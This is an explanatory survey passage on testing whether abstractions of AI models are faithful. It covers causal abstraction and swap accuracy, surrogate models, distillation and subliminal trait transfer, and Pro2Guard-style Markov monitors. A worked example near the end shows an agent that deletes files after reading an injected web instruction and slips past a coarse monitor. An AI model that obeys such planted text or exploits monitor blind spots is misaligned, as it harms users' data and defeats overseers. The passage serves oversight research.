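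These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger deviations. Their results show that a simplification can pass a test on familiar inputs and fail on new ones, but not how often this happens in large models.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping internal states

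Researchers who study larger models often use causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm when someone changes the internal state of both. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present it as a general theory for this kind of work. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and i an intervention on the network. A map τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω translates interventions. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention that ω covers,

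$$\tau\bigl(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\bigr)=\mathrm{Run}\bigl(H_{\omega(i)}\bigr).$$

Intervening in the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening in the algorithm. An MDP homomorphism must satisfy the same kind of condition, with the state abstraction φ in place of τ and the action maps in place of ω.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm computes a variable for each pair, recording whether it matches, and then compares the two variables.

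To test whether a network uses the second variable, researchers record the activations thought to hold it while the network runs on one input, then insert them into a run on another. If the receiving input has a matching first pair and a mismatched second pair, the original answer is no. The algorithm predicts that inserting activations from an input whose second pair matches will change the answer to yes. The share of such swaps in which the network does what the algorithm predicts is called interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, concentrated on swaps that change the output, to isolate the effect of the intervention.

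A variable often doesn't have its own set of neurons. In a network trained on the pairs task, researchers could not match the two variables to separate sets of neurons, but they could match them to separate sets of directions after rotating the activation space. A method called distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training it to make the network's responses match the algorithm's.

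The inserted activations come from runs on actual inputs, so even a perfect score covers only the internal states those inputs produce. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) notes that definitions of exact abstraction usually assume a fixed environment and do not specify how the abstraction depends on it. A stricter definition by Beckers and Halpern requires the abstraction to hold in every environment.

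### When every algorithm fits

A rotation can only recombine activations linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can instead be any reversible function, then under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must retain enough information to identify the input, and for every possible output, it must have an activation that leads to that output. The network must solve the task and have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly speaking, if an activation identifies the input, a complicated enough map can use it to calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm. When a swap should change the output, the map can supply an activation that changes it. The match then reflects the map's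 calculations, and the network itself may never compute the variable.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the pairs task, a flexible map reached over 80% swap accuracy on a network with random weights. They then tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right continuation is "Ana". Flexible maps reached 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

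As the largest model trained, a linear map's swap accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence for linear maps but say they can't justify it formally. Using only linear maps avoids the problem of fitting everything, but it could miss features that a network encodes nonlinearly.

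The flexible maps had low swap accuracy when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

### Does a good abstraction predict new behavior?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem, but they reply that an unrestricted map may show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense without explaining much about the network. They say a good explanation should help predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs or after further training. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. An overseer can test a map the same way, by fitting it on one kind of input and checking it on another.

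In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate the key variables for five tasks inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

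For each new input, the researchers took the activations that should hold the key variable and inserted them into runs on familiar inputs that the model had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the algorithm predicts, they treated this as a sign that the model had processed the new input in the usual way and answered it correctly. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

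This method scored 0.86 with the changed currency, versus 0.63 for the model's own confidence. In the task about who receives an object, it scored 0.997 with names from another language, versus 0.77 for confidence. It was the best method on eight of the ten changes, but confidence scored higher on longer inputs in an instruction-following task, at 0.93 versus 0.86.

This result is compatible with that of Friedman and colleagues, who replaced part of the network and tested whether the simplified model reproduced the original's behavior. Huang and colleagues ran the original on each new input and used the abstraction only to check whether the model was using a familiar mechanism. This check is easier, and it warns an overseer that an answer may be wrong without predicting the wrong answer. However, it requires knowing at least part of the algorithm, and the new inputs didn't change the task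 itself.

High swap accuracy isn't enough even for this purpose. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that had nearly perfect swap accuracy but predicted correctness poorly. They think this is probably because the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

An average swap accuracy can hide differences between inputs, just as average fidelity can. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for groups in which nearly all pairs are connected. Using prompts that list ten people and what each one did, they tested the hypothesis that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds a person by position in the list. Only 24% of all pairs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last one. A classifier reading the model's internal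 features picked out new prompts on which swap accuracy was 98%. These prompts were of the same kind as the originals, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would recognize an unfamiliar kind of failure.

Their second example needs more caution. In Llama-3.1-8B, a map meant to isolate the language spoken in a city had a swap accuracy of only 14.3%. Li and colleagues found groups consisting almost entirely of cities with one language, English or Spanish, and swap accuracy within these groups was about 98%. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would also pass. Only swaps between groups could show whether the map captures language, and they mostly failed. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the map does not represent language in general.

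### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

All these tests need access to a model's activations, and companies rarely give outsiders that access for their most capable models. An auditor could study an open model instead and assume that a closed one works similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text.

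They measured each model's leaning as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of "yes" to its probability of "no". Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far the leaning moved, which they call the sentence's attribution. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains.

| Inputs | Median r² for leanings | Median r² for attributions |
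|---|---|---|
| all questions | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| questions whose answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| questions whose answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| answer is yes and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| answer is no and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The first row suggests that models often give the same answer for different reasons. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168. Each deletion creates a slightly new input, so an open model can match a closed one on the original questions and still poorly predict the closed model's responses when the text changes.

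The other rows show that part of the gap comes from pooling questions whose answer is yes with questions whose answer is no. Suppose two models' leanings both average +2 when the answer is yes and −2 when it is no, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. Their pooled r² is (4/5)² = 0.64, although neither model's leaning helps predict the other's once we know the right answer. The order even reverses when we look only at questions that both models get right, although this selects a narrow part of the data. The pooled score therefore exaggerates how well one model's degree of confidence predicts another's.

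Similarity between models' internals was also a poor predictor of their attributions. Among the open models, the typical r² between two models' attention patterns was about 0.9, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's attributions. Deleting a sentence tended to change two models' internal states by similar amounts but in different directions relative to the answer.

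An open model can still help predict a closed model's behavior on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. For the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple method based on shared words. For the other two-thirds, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions where its predictions were reliable.

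The study covers only questions with a few fixed answers. It also leaves out the GPT-5 and Claude families, whose providers don't release the necessary probabilities, so auditors can't run the same check on some of the models they most want to understand.

### Students that copy a teacher's outputs

Distillation also produces a surrogate, by training a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Two studies from 2025 show that the student can lack some of the teacher's properties, or acquire properties that its training data do not appear to contain.

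Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with models trained to suppress an ability. Such a model no longer shows the ability, but a little further training usually brings it back. This happened even when the model's outputs had closely matched those of a model that never learned the ability. Lee and colleagues then trained a randomly initialized student model on the suppressed model's outputs. The student behaved the same way, but the hidden ability was much harder to restore.

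This is an advantage for a developer who deploys the student, but a problem for an overseer who studies the student to learn about the teacher. The teacher may have a dangerous ability even if further training fails to bring it out in the student and the two models give the same outputs on every test.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these sequences named owls as its favorite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Harmful traits also transferred, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations from the data. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

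A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output on some input. The outputs then differ by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The part of this movement in the direction of Δ has the sign of

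$$\Delta^{\top}\bigl(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\bigr)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If the student starts from unrelated weights, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the teacher's weights are not a small change away from the student's, so the argument doesn't apply.

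An overseer can't tell from the training outputs alone what a student model has inherited from its teacher. Training on number sequences can pass a trait to one student and not to another, even though both may match the teacher equally well on those sequences.

### Route models that fail after a detour

A language model can also act as a surrogate for an environment if used to predict what happens next. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York City. Given a start and a destination, the models proposed a legal next turn almost every time and usually found a valid route.

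But predicting legal turns is a weak test. In a city where nearly every intersection allows a driver to turn left, turn right or go straight, a model could pass without tracking the taxi's position. Vafa and colleagues therefore used the principle from automata theory that two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. If two trips have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations for both. If they have reached different intersections, it should accept some continuation for one and not for the other. The models often failed these tests. A street map reconstructed from one model's routes contained streets that don't exist and would have to pass over others.

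The errors had little effect until the taxi left its planned route. When Vafa and colleagues replaced about 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from a model trained on shortest paths fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. The share fell much less for a model trained on random walks, which cover many more of the positions a taxi can reach after a wrong turn.

The tests for shared continuations come close to checking for bisimulation, but they require a true map of the city. An overseer of a language model usually has no such map. The overseer can still force a detour in a simulator and see whether the model's predictions recover.

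### Markov chains learned from agents' runs

A state is harder to define for agents built on language models, because an agent's next action can depend on its whole context, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Few contexts occur twice, so an overseer who treated each one as a state would have almost no repeated visits from which to estimate transition probabilities.

*Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) groups contexts by facts that matter to a safety rule. For a household robot, these could be whether the microwave is on and whether there is metal in it. Each combination of facts is one abstract state. From recorded runs, the method estimates the probability of moving from group g to group g′ as

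$$\hat P(g'\mid g)=\frac{\text{number of moves from } g \text{ to } g'}{\text{number of moves from } g}.$$

A model checker then computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each group. While the agent runs, a monitor looks up the current group and intervenes if the probability is above a chosen threshold. In tests with household agents, the system intervened early in up to 93.6% of unsafe tasks when the threshold was low. In tests with self-driving vehicles, it predicted all traffic violations and collisions, in some cases more than 38 seconds ahead.

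The list of facts determines what the monitor can detect. Suppose an agent tidies a computer's files, and the abstract states record only whether it has selected files for deletion and whether a backup exists. In 1,000 recorded runs, the agent reaches the state "files selected, no backup" once per run. In 20 of those runs, it has earlier read a web page containing an instruction to delete everything. It deletes the files in 10 of those 20 runs and in none of the other 980. The chain gives a deletion probability of 1% in this state, so a monitor with a threshold of 10% does nothing, even in the runs where the agent has read the page and the true probability is 50%.

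Adding "has read text from an untrusted source" to the list would separate the two kinds of run. The estimate for the dangerous kind would then be 50%, but it would be based on only 20 runs, so the 95% confidence interval would be about 27% to 73%. Wang and colleagues use statistical bounds to limit such sampling error. The bounds can't be used to detect that a group mixes contexts in which the agent behaves differently, because the chain doesn't record the difference.

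Like safety labels, the list of facts also limits which questions an overseer can ask. If it has no fact about private data, the chain can't give the probability that the agent will leak any. Because the chain is an on-policy model, the overseer needs new runs, including some with the web page, whenever a new version of the language model replaces the old one.
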